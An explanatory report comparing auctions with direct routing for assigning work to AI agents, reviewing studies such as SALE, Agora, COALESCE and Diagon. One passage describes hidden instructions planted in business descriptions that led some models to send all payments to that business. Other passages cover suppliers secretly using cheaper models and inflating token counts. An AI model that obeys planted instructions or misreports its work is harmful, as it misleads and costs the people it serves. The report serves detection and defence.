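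An assigner should look for bidder names that share a payment account, bid well below cost or never compete for the same task. The most direct protection is to verify who owns each name and treat all of an owner's names as one bidder. If the assigner can't verify owners, separate auctions or first-price payments may be safer than VCG payments.

False names can also hide a bad record. In another experiment, Karten and colleagues had twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers. One owner controlled some of the sellers, all of which advertised poor cars as better ones. When a name's approval rate fell below 30%, the owner replaced that name with a new one that started at 80%. The owner collected less than 5% of all revenue when it controlled three of the twelve sellers, and 10% to 17% when it controlled nine. With nine, buyers also made about 40% fewer purchases, which hurt the honest sellers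 too.

Approval rates fell to between 40% and 50% for the false names but stayed near 100% for honest sellers. Buyers didn't use this difference consistently. With six false names, instructing them to compare each car's price, description and seller rating cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%. An assigner can also start new suppliers on small tasks with reliable tests, so that a supplier that has lost trust can't regain it immediately by changing its name.

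### Winners that don't deliver what they promised

A supplier may deliberately exaggerate its skill. Its records will look like those of an honestly overconfident supplier, because both succeed less often than they said they would. The assigner can use past results to correct for both, but a dishonest supplier may respond by exaggerating more or changing its name. A refundable deposit makes changing names more expensive.

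A supplier can also promise one model and use a cheaper one. For example, a supplier that promises the software company's large agent for bug fixes but secretly uses the medium one saves $1.50 per attempt, while its success rate falls from 90% to 70%. *Pay for the Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem using game theory.

If the company pays $6 for each success and nothing for a failure, switching to the cheaper agent loses the supplier $1.20 in average revenue but saves it $1.50, leaving it 30 cents ahead. The payment rule used by Chen and colleagues removes this incentive by making the supplier $10 better off after a success than after a failure, which is the full value of the fix. Switching then loses the supplier $2.00 in average revenue to save $1.50. The supplier would gain by switching only if the cheaper agent created more value on average, net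 of its cost.

The assigner may be able to detect the substitution from the records if the tasks are similar enough. The promised large agent would fail on seven or more of 30 bugs only about 3% of the time, while the medium agent would do so 84% of the time. The assigner can also mix old bugs with known fixes in with the new ones, without telling the supplier which are which.

Paying by token gives providers another way to cheat. The same text can be divided into tokens in different ways, and a provider can report a division with more tokens than the model used. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that paying by character removes this incentive. Audits help only partly, since a provider can add unnecessary reasoning and still escape a strong statistical test (*Strategic Self-Consistency*, 2026). Paying a fixed price for a successful result avoids both problems, because extra tokens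 then earn the provider nothing.

### Taking the first offer

Even honest bids help little if the assigner chooses badly among them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which language-model agents looked for restaurants or building contractors for customers, while other agents sent proposals for the businesses. A customer benefited only if the purchase met every requirement, so a good agent would find the cheapest business that met them all.

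The customers' agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. This typically gave the business that replied fastest a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but when choosing contractors it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

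When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists included more unsuitable businesses, and that the agents then accepted poor early offers. When the agents received only the three best matches, some came close to the best possible result.

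An auction with sealed bids and a deadline avoids this bias if a program ranks the bids by a fixed score. If a language model has to read written proposals, the assigner should give it all of them at once, in random order. The assigner can then repeat some comparisons with the proposals in a different order. If the winner often changes, the order is affecting the choice.

The results of bargaining also depend on the model that does it. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees. When the researchers reran the markets with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. An assigner with a weaker model than its suppliers may therefore be better off using sealed bids than negotiating with a carefully written prompt.

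### Failures under direct assignment

Direct assignment avoids manipulated bids, but its records and descriptions can also be wrong. An orchestrator that chooses agents by their self-descriptions can be misled by false claims. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors and hidden instructions to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to a business whose description contained hidden instructions. Fake awards and reviews also influenced the smaller models.

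A small, cheap model may still be vulnerable as an orchestrator. A company can reduce the risk by giving the model measured success rates and a short list of permitted facts about each agent, and leaving out the suppliers' own text. The test for secret substitution can also show when those measurements are out of date. A run of unexpected failures is a reason to measure the agent again, whether or not anyone has been dishonest.

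A router's owner may also favour its own agents. Suppose an outside company runs the router and earns money from the medium agent. If the router sends document searches to that agent instead of the small one, the software company loses 20 cents per search. The success rate stays at 100%, so tracking it alone would not reveal the problem. The software company can detect the favouritism by sending each agent a random sample of searches and comparing cost and success. An auction's operator can also favour its own agents, for example by looking at rival bids before submitting its own.

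Even an honest router can overload the best agent. Suppose an agent can finish an average of ten tasks an hour, and both arrivals and working times vary at random. In a standard queueing model, the average time to complete a task, including the wait, is 30 minutes when eight tasks arrive per hour and two hours when 9.5 arrive. The agent's success rate may not change, so the assigner should also track waiting times. It can send tasks elsewhere when the queue reaches a limit, or weigh success against backlog, as DEALS does. In an auction, a busy agent can ask for a higher price or not bid, but only if its bidding program takes the queue into account.

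A central router is also a single point of failure. If it stops working, agents may sit idle while tasks pile up. The simplest safeguard is for the program that submits tasks to keep a copy of the rule that assigns them by type, and use it whenever the router doesn't respond within a few seconds. A central auctioneer needs the same kind of backup. In Smith's Contract Net, different processors could manage different tasks, so losing one manager didn't stop the others from assigning work.

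### Recovering when an agent drops out

If an agent disappears before starting a task, the method of assignment determines what happens next.

| Method | What happens without the agent |
|---|---|
| One default agent | All work stops unless the assigner has named a backup |
| Rule by task type | The next-best agent for that type takes over |
| Learned router | The router chooses the best estimate among the remaining agents |
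| Best assignment from a cost table | The program recalculates and may move other agents' tasks |
| Auction for one task | The remaining agents bid, possibly at a higher price |
| Sequential auction | The others bid for the missing agent's tasks and keep their own |
| Consensus-based auction | The tasks stay reserved until the other agents delete the missing agent's bids |
| Chain of sales | Prices may collapse if a step has only one buyer left |

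An auction passes over an absent agent automatically, because that agent doesn't bid. A router that assigns tasks directly may keep sending them to the absent agent until they fail, unless it first checks that the agent is running. With that check, direct assignment can recover at least as quickly as an auction. If the large agent goes offline, the software company's rule can immediately send bugs to the medium agent, which lowers the average gain by only 50 cents per bug. An auction is more useful when the assigner doesn't know which of the remaining agents is suitable or free.

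Neither an auction nor direct assignment automatically detects an agent that crashes during a task. If the only safeguard is a 15-minute time limit, a crash after one minute goes unnoticed for another 14. If the agent has to report progress every minute, the assigner can respond after one or two missed reports. The agent should also save partial work where the assigner can reach it, or its replacement will have to start over.

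For urgent work, an assigner can ask the runner-up in an auction to keep its bid open until the winner delivers, perhaps for a small fee. This avoids a second auction in which the remaining agents know that the assigner is in a hurry. Under direct assignment, the assigner can instead name a backup agent with enough spare capacity.

Before the replacement starts, the assigner should withdraw the first agent's permission to act. Otherwise, an agent that has only lost its connection may reconnect and finish the job, and customers could receive the same product notice twice. The replacement should also run on a different provider's systems, since an outage at one provider can disable every agent that depends on it.

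## How auction systems have fared against routers

Several research groups have built auctions for language-model agents and compared them with routers or with a single strong model. The auctions usually perform better, but it is often hard to tell why, because the systems tend to differ in more than how they choose an agent.

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a small experiment that tried three ways of doing 15 handwritten tasks, split equally between coding, reasoning and synthesis.

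| Method | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| A hub that split each task among three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |
| A market in which three models bid | 7.2 | $1.34 |

The market did best on reasoning, where it averaged 7.1, compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the hub. Much of that lead came from one probability problem that only the market solved. The market could give a task to another worker if the first worker's answer was bad. A cascade does the same without bids, so the result may reflect the benefit of a second attempt rather than of bidding. On coding tasks, the market failed to find a worker in 4 of its 15 runs.

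### Four questions to ask of a comparison

1. Did both methods have the same agents, information, retries and budget? In the simulated market of 110 models, for example, the bidders had more detailed estimates than the router.
2. Did the researchers count the cost of bidding? This includes the cost of any model that scores the bidders, as in News Market.
3. Did the bidders have any reason to lie? If they didn't, the result may help a company that owns all its agents, but it reveals little about outside suppliers.
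4. Is the gain larger than the variation between runs? The central chooser's lead in MarketBench was not.

Answering the last question often takes more tasks than researchers use. Suppose two methods give different results on 10% of tasks, and one is really 3 percentage points better. At the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 870 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

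### SALE: bidding with plans

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, ask each agent for a plan instead of a price or a chance of success. For a bug in the invoicing module, a plan might name the function to change and the tests to run, which tells an assigner more than a bare "80%". Their system, SALE (Strategy Auctions for Workload Efficiency), works as follows:

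1. Every agent writes a short plan for the task.
2. The system estimates each agent's cost by multiplying its price per token by the length of its plan. Earlier research had found that longer plans tend to lead to longer runs and more failures.
3. All the agents rate every plan from 0 to 5, including their own. The plan's value combines these ratings with a measure of how unpredictable its wording is, which serves as a rough sign of how much information it contains.
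4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value becomes the provisional winner. The weights in this score come from a set of training tasks.
5. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner see winning and losing plans from similar past auctions, and each submits a revised plan.
6. If a revised plan has a better score, it wins. The winning agent then carries out its own plan.

The agents were four sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and prices from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. The 753 search and coding tasks took human experts from a few seconds to an hour. The smallest agent did about 90% as well as the largest on the easiest tasks, but only about 21% as well on the hardest. Assigning tasks to the smallest agent could therefore save money on easy tasks but would give much worse results on hard ones.

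The table compares SALE with the largest agent, three routers and a cascade. The price is an average per million tokens.

| Method | Search: solved | Search: price | Coding: solved | Coding: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest agent alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Nearest-neighbour router (WTP) | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| Router trained on cost and accuracy (CARROT) | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
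| Router trained on accuracy (TO-Router) | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| Cascade (FrugalGPT) | 61.0% | $0.51 | 50.4% | $0.57 |
| SALE without past auctions | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| SALE | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

SALE solved more tasks than every alternative, and only the nearest-neighbour router on coding cost less. The conference version of *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* reports that, compared with giving every task to the largest agent, SALE reduced use of that agent by 53% and cost by 35%. The agent's workload fell by 65% for search and 40% for coding.

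These savings are in price per token, not spending per task. Replacing the $0.36 agent with a $0.16 one cuts the price by 56%, but if the cheaper agent needs twice as many tokens, spending falls by only 11%. Alazraki and colleagues found that larger agents needed fewer tokens on simple tasks but not consistently on complex ones. The reported saving is therefore most likely to be too high for simple tasks.

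The auction took less than 1% of the computing and the time on average, because carrying out a task used tens of thousands to millions of tokens. Its share would be much larger for a task that needed only a one-line answer.

The gains also look larger than the run-to-run variation. SALE's results depend on task order because its record of past auctions grows as it works, so Alazraki and colleagues averaged results over five random orders. The standard deviation was about half a point, compared with gains of 3.5 points for search and 2.7 for coding. The gain on the hardest search tasks is less certain. The scores are consistent with a group of only 32 tasks, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.3% would be about one more task solved.

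### Is SALE a market?

Fradkin and Krishnan object that SALE isn't literally a market, because its agents don't base bids on their own expected success and cost under rules that reward honesty. SALE calculates the cost from a known price and the length of the plan, and no one is paid.

A company that owns all the agents can ignore this objection, but it matters a great deal when outside suppliers own them. A supplier could halve its estimated cost by writing a plan half as long, without changing how it would do the work. It could also score its own plan 5 and its rivals' plans 0. SALE has no payment rule to discourage either.

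The experiment suggests that agents' plans contain useful information about individual tasks, which their stated chances of success often lack. Alazraki and colleagues found that the largest agent sometimes answered from memory when it should have searched, or skipped basic checks. These habits were visible in its plans. Even without past auctions, choosing agents by their plans beat the largest agent by 2.6 points on search and 1.5 on coding.

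The routers used only the task description, while SALE's score used four plans and ratings from all four agents, including the largest. Without past auctions to draw on, the largest agent contributed most to the system's accuracy in every group of tasks, even where another agent did more of the work. A company that removed it to save money would also lose its ratings. A fairer comparison would use a router that had the same plans and ratings, although such a router would be hard to distinguish from SALE.

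### Agora: correcting stated confidence

In Agora, Zhou and colleagues auction each step of a task separately. A planning model first splits the task into at most four steps and merges any that depend closely on each other. Each auction uses the score described earlier, which weighs an agent's confidence, corrected using past results on similar tasks, against its price and speed. A final model combines the results of the steps.

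Each test used two models. The scientific programming test, for example, used Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The table gives scores in percent, and the third column gives the score of the best router or cascade that Zhou and colleagues tried on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Better model alone | Best router or cascade | Auction with uncorrected confidence | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
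| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 68.1 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 45.4 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in scientific papers) | 48.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With uncorrected confidence, the auction did worse than the better model alone on four of the five benchmarks. Correction improved every result, and for Grok 4.1 it cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 22 points to 2. The weakest result was on SciCode, where the correction came from competitive programming problems and may not have suited scientific code.

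Agora's lead on MMLU-Pro has several causes. Planning alone raised the better model's score from 68.1% to 70.0%. Adding the auction raised it another 1.9 points, but 1.2 of those came from using the answer key to tell the system whether its earlier answers were right. An assigner usually has no answer key, though it may have tests for code. The auction itself accounts for the remaining 0.7 points, or about 14 of the 2,000 questions, which could easily be chance.

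AIME is too small to support strong conclusions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It has 30 problems, and the auction solved only one more than planning alone. The single-model scores also came from a separate, outside evaluation.

The strongest evidence is from SPIQA, where the steps were fixed in advance, so planning played no part. Grok was better at finding the right figure (85% against 67%), while Qwen was better at reasoning about it (48% against 43% by the strict standard). Agora gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen 32% of the reasoning. None of the baselines tested the simple rule of sending every search to Grok and all the reasoning to Qwen. Bidding may have improved on that rule by directing to Qwen the reasoning steps that most needed it, but the test doesn't show by how much.

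The comparison is also weak evidence about cost, because the main results used a setting that almost ignored it. Every bid required an extra call to a model, so two agents bidding on four steps could make up to eight calls before any work began. An assigner can give cost more weight. On MathVision, doing so raised the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5% but lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%.

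### A reverse auction with better-informed sellers

Chen and colleagues tested an auction in which sellers know more than the buyer. Each seller had a small program trained to predict from a question whether the seller's model would answer it correctly. The researchers compared the auction with five routers and cascades on six benchmarks, using recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 70B. They scored each method by its average accuracy over a range of costs.

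Without any special information, the auction came first on all six benchmarks. It led the best alternative by 3.0 points on short programming tasks, 1.7 on school mathematics, and half a point or less on the other four. The sellers' programs reported their forecasts unaltered, so a buyer could have run the same 11 programs itself and made the same choices without an auction.

Chen and colleagues then gave the sellers extra information by mixing either the results on similar past questions or the true result into each forecast. The table shows two of the benchmarks.

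| Method | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Best router | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| Auction, no extra information | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| Auction, 20% weight on similar past questions | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| Auction, 10% weight on the true result | 90.0 | 97.2 |

Even a small weight on the true result helps a lot because the forecasts are often close. Suppose two sellers forecast 78% and 80%, but only the first would be right. A 10% weight on the true result raises the first forecast to 80.2% and lowers the second to 72%, so the first seller wins.

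No real seller knows the result in advance, so the last row is an upper limit. The row above it is more realistic, but a nearest-neighbour router uses the same kind of information. Neither row measures what an outside supplier knows.

The auction does have a practical advantage when models are added or removed. The buyer's computing time stayed almost constant as the number of sellers rose from three to 11, because each seller did its own forecasting. The central router that Chen and colleagues used for comparison needed retraining and became much slower. But the auction had to send every question to every seller, so message traffic grew with the number of sellers.

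### Outsourcing and subcontracting

The remaining systems let agents buy help with parts of a job. In *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026), agents compete in procurement auctions, and a winner can subcontract parts of the work through further auctions. According to Gemp and colleagues, the agents estimate only their own costs, and a single model estimates the value of the work.

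This division suits agents that are bad at judging their own chances of success, but it still relies on their cost estimates, which were far too low in MarketBench. Subcontracting can also add a profit margin at each level. Suppose a diagnosis costs $1, a fix costs $2, and each agent adds 20% to its costs. The diagnoser charges the fixer $1.20, which brings the fixer's total to $3.20, and the assigner pays $3.84 for work that costs $3. Close rivals at both levels would reduce these margins. A fair comparison with a planner should give the planner the agents' past costs, since otherwise it tests access to cost data as well as the method of assignment.

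Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, describe a system in which an agent decides whether to do each part of a job itself or hire a contractor:

1. The client agent splits the job into parts.
2. It looks for contractors whose skills match each part.
3. It adds the contractor's price to the costs of delay, data transfer, fitting the result into the larger job and the risk of relying on another agent.
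4. It compares that total with the cost of doing the part itself, and hires a contractor if the skills match and the total is lower.

Bhatt and colleagues report an average saving of 41.8% in 239 simulated runs, but 20.3% on 240 real tasks of four types, using GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The real-task figure is better evidence, because a simulation's savings depend on the costs and skills its designers assume.

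Most of the real saving also disappeared when the client always followed its own rule, falling from 20.3% to 1.9%. To reach the higher figure, the client had to ignore the rule occasionally and choose at random, a method called epsilon-greedy exploration. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a basic weakness of the decision rule. Occasional random choices can be valuable, but a direct assigner can make them too. To show that the rule adds anything, a test would have to compare a client using the rule with one that outsources the same share of work at random.

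### The four tests side by side

The table applies the four questions to the systems with measured results.

| Question | SALE | Agora | Reverse auction (Chen and colleagues) | COALESCE, real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agents and information? | Same agents, but only SALE used plans and ratings | Same agents, but Agora also had a planner on some tests | Same recorded answers, but different forecasting programs | Random choices produced most of the saving |
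| Same retries and budget? | One agent per task, except in the cascade | Main results almost ignored cost | Same range of costs | Cost was the result being measured |
| Bidding cost counted? | Yes, under 1% of the total | Number of calls given, but no price | Message traffic measured separately | Decision rule includes the costs of using a contractor |
| Reason to lie? | None in the test, but outside suppliers would have one | None in the test, but outside suppliers would have one | The payment rule allows for it, but the test used honest programs | Contractors that set prices could ask for more than their costs |
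| Gain larger than the variation? | Yes overall, but unclear for the hardest searches | Unclear on AIME and MMLU-Pro, more convincing on SPIQA | Lead of half a point or less on four of six benchmarks | Saving falls from 20.3% to 1.9% without random choices |

An assigner with its own agents can separate the value of the bids from the value of the auction by comparing three methods on the same tasks: a router that sees only the task and past results, a router that also sees every bid or plan, and an auction. All three should have the same number of attempts, and the comparison should count the resources used to collect bids for the last two. If the second router beats the first, the bids contain useful information. If the auction beats the second router, the auction's rules also improve the results.

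## Write a rule for switching between the two

An assigner with many kinds of task will probably need both auctions and direct assignment, and a rule for choosing between them. In *Agent Exchange*, a design for an auction platform for AI agents that first appeared in July 2025, the platform holds an auction when there are enough qualified bidders and assigns the work directly when there aren't.

### Auctions at two levels

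For each job, the platform decides twice whether to take bids or assign directly. It first gives the job to a hub, a team of agents that offers to do whole jobs, much like a building contractor with its own workers. The hub then divides the work among its agents. The two decisions give four configurations, and the table lists the human markets that the design compares them to.

| | The hub assigns work to its agents | The hub's agents bid for the work |
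|---|---|---|
| Hubs bid for the job | Cloud computing, advertising slots | Large construction projects |
| The user picks a hub | Long-term partnerships | Outsourcing to a firm that takes bids internally |

Hubs bid if at least N of them qualify, and agents bid if the hub has a diverse enough group of them. Otherwise the platform matches skills to the task and pays a standard price based on past deals. The 2025 design gives no value for N and doesn't define "diverse enough". Its simulation does measure liquidity, meaning how much competition a market offers:

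liquidity = number of agents / (variance of quality + 1)

| Market | Agents | Variance of quality | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 0.05 | 8.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| Low | 3 | 0.15 | 2.6 |

This formula is little more than a count of agents. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so nine agents have a liquidity of at least 7.2 however much they differ in quality, while six identical agents have only 6.0. The formula also ignores prices and ownership, so nine agents that belong to one supplier would count as a highly competitive market.

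### What the simulation tested

The simulation used ten agents modelled on real software tools and ran five methods on three kinds of job, 30 times in each market. The last column gives the variation in quality across markets, the design's measure of robustness, where lower is better.

| Method | Average quality | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest capable agent | 0.939 | 0.086 |
| Best match of skills | 0.939 | 0.088 |
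| Highest past success rate (greedy choice) | 0.938 | 0.091 |
| Auction | 0.934 | 0.089 |
| Random choice | 0.929 | 0.098 |

Three direct rules had slightly better quality than the auction, and two of them were also more robust, although the accompanying text calls the auction the most robust. The auction's lead over random choice is also doubtful, because the averages and standard deviations imply a standardised difference of about 0.08, not the reported 0.42. With 270 runs per method, a lead that small could easily be chance.

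The simulation left little room for the methods to perform differently. The agents' past success rates ran from 95% to almost 100%, but the simulation capped every agent's chance of success at 95%. On the easier parts of a job, all ten agents therefore had the same chance apart from random noise. The "auction" was a weighted score of known skills, quality, cost and time. All the simulated agents were honest, and none had private information to reveal. The simulation also didn't test switching between methods, since each run used one method throughout.

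The 2026 version of *Agent Exchange*, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that competitive selection at several levels improves results over direct assignment, which would reverse the 2025 ranking. But the abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or a threshold for switching, and it doesn't mention dishonest bidders.

A more elaborate simulation doesn't settle whether auctions beat direct assignment either. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another. The agents come from five model families, and each has one of five sets of skills. Each agent posts two tasks per round, which it can't do itself, and chooses among sealed bids that contain a price and a written proposal. After subtracting computing costs, the market produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as a version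 in which every agent did its own work. However, agents working alone couldn't pass a task outside their field to a specialist. A router that sent coding tasks to the coding agents might have achieved much of the same gain without bids.

### Five questions in order

Since no study supplies a tested threshold, an assigner has to work out its own. It can do this for each type of task by asking five questions:

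1. Who owns the agents? If they all have one owner, skip question 3.
2. Can the assigner check the result soon after the work is done? If not, choose an agent with a good record, offer a fixed price and inspect samples.
3. Does the best agent have a close rival with a different owner? If not, make that agent's supplier an offer.
4. Would bids lead to a better choice or a lower price? If not, assign directly.
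5. Do the bids cost less than they add? If so, hold an auction for each task. If not, use a mixed form that needs fewer bids.

The assigner can answer the first three questions from its records and a few trial runs, but the last two need a separate test. Asking them in this order also avoids wasted effort, because a low bid is little use if nobody can tell good work from bad.

On the first question, agents that a company has trained to maximise their separate profits count as having different owners.

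Diagon shows why the second question comes so early. After seeing the work, the agent that posted a task could pay anywhere from half to all of the agreed price. About 42% of deals ended in disputes. Liu and colleagues found that the agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures but had trouble judging anything in between, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work. A supplier that expects to be underpaid will ask for a higher price or not bid, which is another reason to agree on a test before the auction.

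To answer the third question, the assigner can use the comparison of average gains described earlier, with an in-house agent as the rival. In a chain of sales like the one Gemp and colleagues tested, it has to ask the question about each step.

When outside suppliers are involved, the fourth question has two parts, because their bids may reveal who is best for the task and may also lower the price even if the assigner already knows who is best. Fradkin and Krishnan found forecasting errors, so the assigner should correct the bids before measuring what they add.

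The last two answers combine into one figure:

net benefit = gain with bids − gain from direct assignment − cost of the bids − cost of delay and staff time

With outside suppliers, each gain is what the assigner keeps after paying for the work. The auction should be compared with the best direct method available, which may be a cascade.

### Mixed forms

If the net benefit is negative only because bids are expensive, the assigner can keep some of the competition and ask for fewer bids.

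The assigner can draw up a shortlist from past results and invite only those agents to bid. In Agora, Zhou and colleagues make an extra query for each bid, so ten agents and four steps require 40 queries. A shortlist of three agents per step reduces that to 12. New agents may then never get a chance to build a record, so the assigner can reserve one place on each shortlist for an agent picked at random from the rest.

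*Holos* (2026), a system for coordinating very large numbers of agents, keeps its shortlist open in another way, by accepting volunteers. A dispatcher selects agents whose described skills are similar enough to the task and also announces the task on topic channels, where other agents can check whether they are suited and free before volunteering. A trained model then picks the winner from both groups by predicting how useful each assignment would be.

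If a language model draws up the shortlist, it probably shouldn't see which model each supplier uses. When Liu and colleagues revealed this to the agents in Diagon, trade between model families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected.

The assigner can also make all the forecasts itself and ask suppliers only for a price. This suits agents that are bad at judging their own chances of success. *IEMAS* comes close to this approach because its platform makes the forecasts.

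A posted price removes the need for bids. The assigner can hold auctions for a few weeks to find the going rate and then offer a fixed price slightly above it. If suppliers often refuse, the price is too low. If several accept at once every time, the assigner can try a lower one. This works best for small tasks that cost a supplier about the same every time.

The last option is a standing contract. Suppliers bid for all the tasks of one type over a set period, and the assigner holds a new auction when the contract ends. Each supplier then prepares one bid for hundreds of tasks. The results in Diagon support some form of batching. Its agents spent tokens on every decision to bid, hire or pay, and Liu and colleagues found that a contract for a single task couldn't cover those costs. Their main experiments used contracts for ten similar tasks.

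The best length for such a contract depends on how quickly prices change. As a made-up example, suppose an auction costs $30 in total, the company has 300 tasks a month, and the market price falls by 5 cents per task each month while the contract price stays fixed.

| Time between auctions | Auction cost per month | Average overpayment per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $30.00 | $7.50 | $37.50 |
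| 2 months | $15.00 | $15.00 | $30.00 |
| 6 months | $5.00 | $45.00 | $50.00 |

The total is lowest when the number of months between auctions is

√(2 × cost of an auction / (tasks per month × monthly fall in price))

which is √(60/15) = 2 here. Prices for AI work may fall in jumps when a new model comes out, so the contract should let the assigner hold an early auction.

A standing contract also gives the current supplier an advantage, because it gets to know the company's code while its rivals don't. The company can reduce this advantage by requiring the supplier to hand over its notes and by giving the runner-up a tenth of the work. Frequent changes of supplier also do harm. When Liu and colleagues replaced Diagon's agents six times as fast as usual, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

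### When nobody bids

If an auction gets no bids, raising the price is the right response only when the price was too low, not when the agents were busy or ineligible. Diagon raises the price whatever the cause. If a task gets no bids, or the poster rejects every bid, the task enters a "surge pool", where the reward rises by 15% after each failed match until an agent accepts, so it roughly doubles after five failures.

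An assigner that copies this rule should add a price limit based on its best alternative. Suppose the software company offers a $10 bug fix to outside suppliers, pays only for success, and can otherwise use its own medium agent for an average gain of $6.50. A supplier with a 90% chance of success is the better choice only if 0.9 × ($10 − price) exceeds $6.50, which means a price below $2.78. The offers would start at $1.80 and rise to $2.07, $2.38 and $2.74. If no supplier accepted, the medium agent would get the bug.

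If the supplier spends $2.00 on an attempt, it needs $2.22 to break even, so it could accept the third offer. But if it has no rivals and knows the price will rise again, it will wait for $2.74. The company can discourage this by keeping the schedule and the limit secret, or by sometimes giving the bug to its own agent early.

Raising the reward can also attract agents that are unlikely to succeed. Diagon's contractors receive at least half the agreed price whatever the quality of their work, so an agent can profit from a task it expects to fail once the price is more than twice its costs. Paying by result removes that incentive. After two or three refusals, the assigner should check whether the task is possible before raising the price again. Liu and colleagues didn't run Diagon without the surge pool, so the pool's effect on their results is unknown.

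### Avoiding constant switching

A rule that reacts to every small change will keep switching between the two methods. Suppose four suppliers are each available for a random 80% of tasks, independently of one another, and the company holds an auction whenever at least three are available. The company would switch methods about 30 times in every 100 tasks. Suppliers couldn't tell how much work would be open to bids, so they would have little reason to maintain a good bidding program. Programs that learn from past prices would also have less data.

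Two thresholds make the rule much steadier. If the company starts holding auctions when three suppliers are available and stops only when fewer than two are, it switches methods about five times in 100 tasks. It can switch even less often by reviewing the choice once a month, using all the results since the last review, and changing methods only when the net benefit is clearly above or below zero. Between reviews, it should override the choice only in an emergency, such as a supplier going out of business.

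Suppliers may also try to influence the switch. In the 2025 version of the Agent Exchange design, tasks are assigned directly at a standard price when too few suppliers bid. If that price is $4 and auctions usually end at $2.50, suppliers that expect to get the work anyway can earn more by not bidding. The assigner can remove this incentive by capping the direct-assignment price at what it paid in recent auctions with enough bidders.

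### Sending some tasks through the other method

Once the company stops holding auctions, it no longer sees who would have bid or at what price, and if it auctions every task, its records of what direct assignment would achieve go out of date. It can keep both sets of records current by sending a random share of tasks through the method it isn't currently using.

The choice between an auction and direct assignment has to be random. If staff auction only the bugs that look difficult, the auction will seem to perform badly because it gets harder work. A program should pick the method for each task before anyone looks at the details. The company should then compare the two methods separately for each type of task, counting payments, failed attempts, bidding costs, waiting and staff time.

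The size of the share determines how long the test takes. Suppose bugs are worth $10, agents fix about 90% of them, and one method is really 50 cents better per bug. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs the following numbers of bugs.

| Share sent through the other method | Bugs needed in total | Time at 20 bugs per working day |
|---|---|---|
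| 50% | about 1,130 | 11 weeks |
| 10% | about 3,140 | 31 weeks |

It therefore makes sense to split the tasks evenly at first, then reduce the worse method's share to 5% or 10% once the better method is clear. If the worse method is 50 cents worse per bug, giving it 10% of the bugs costs an average of 5 cents per bug. Differences in cost usually show up sooner than differences in success. If document searches always succeed and their costs typically vary by 10 cents, about 130 searches are enough to detect a 5-cent difference.

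Auctioning only a small share of tasks can make auctions look less effective than they would be at a larger scale, because suppliers may not bother to prepare for a few bids a month. The company can avoid this by randomly assigning whole weeks to each method and announcing the schedule in advance, though it then needs many weeks for a reliable comparison.

Diagon also shows the risk of relying on a single trial. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported, based on one run of each condition, that agents told to be honest had more disputes than agents given adversarial instructions. After ten runs of each, they no longer found a general effect of honesty.

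### Three tasks worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. The software company now has three types of task to assign. Its own three agents fix ordinary bugs, outside suppliers search for documents, and other outside suppliers connect customers' accounting systems to the company's software. Each connection is worth $200 to the company.

| Question | Ordinary bugs | Document searches | Accounting systems |
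|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the agents? | The company | Three suppliers | Five suppliers |
| Can it check the result? | Yes, with tests | Yes, staff open the document | Yes, with sample invoices |
| Are there close independent rivals? | Not needed | Yes, costs of 31 and 33 cents | Yes, three similar suppliers |
| What do bids add per task? | 3 cents | 4 cents | $18 |
| What do bids cost per task? | 6 cents | 15 cents | $11 |
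| Method | Direct assignment | Monthly contract | Shortlist, then bids |

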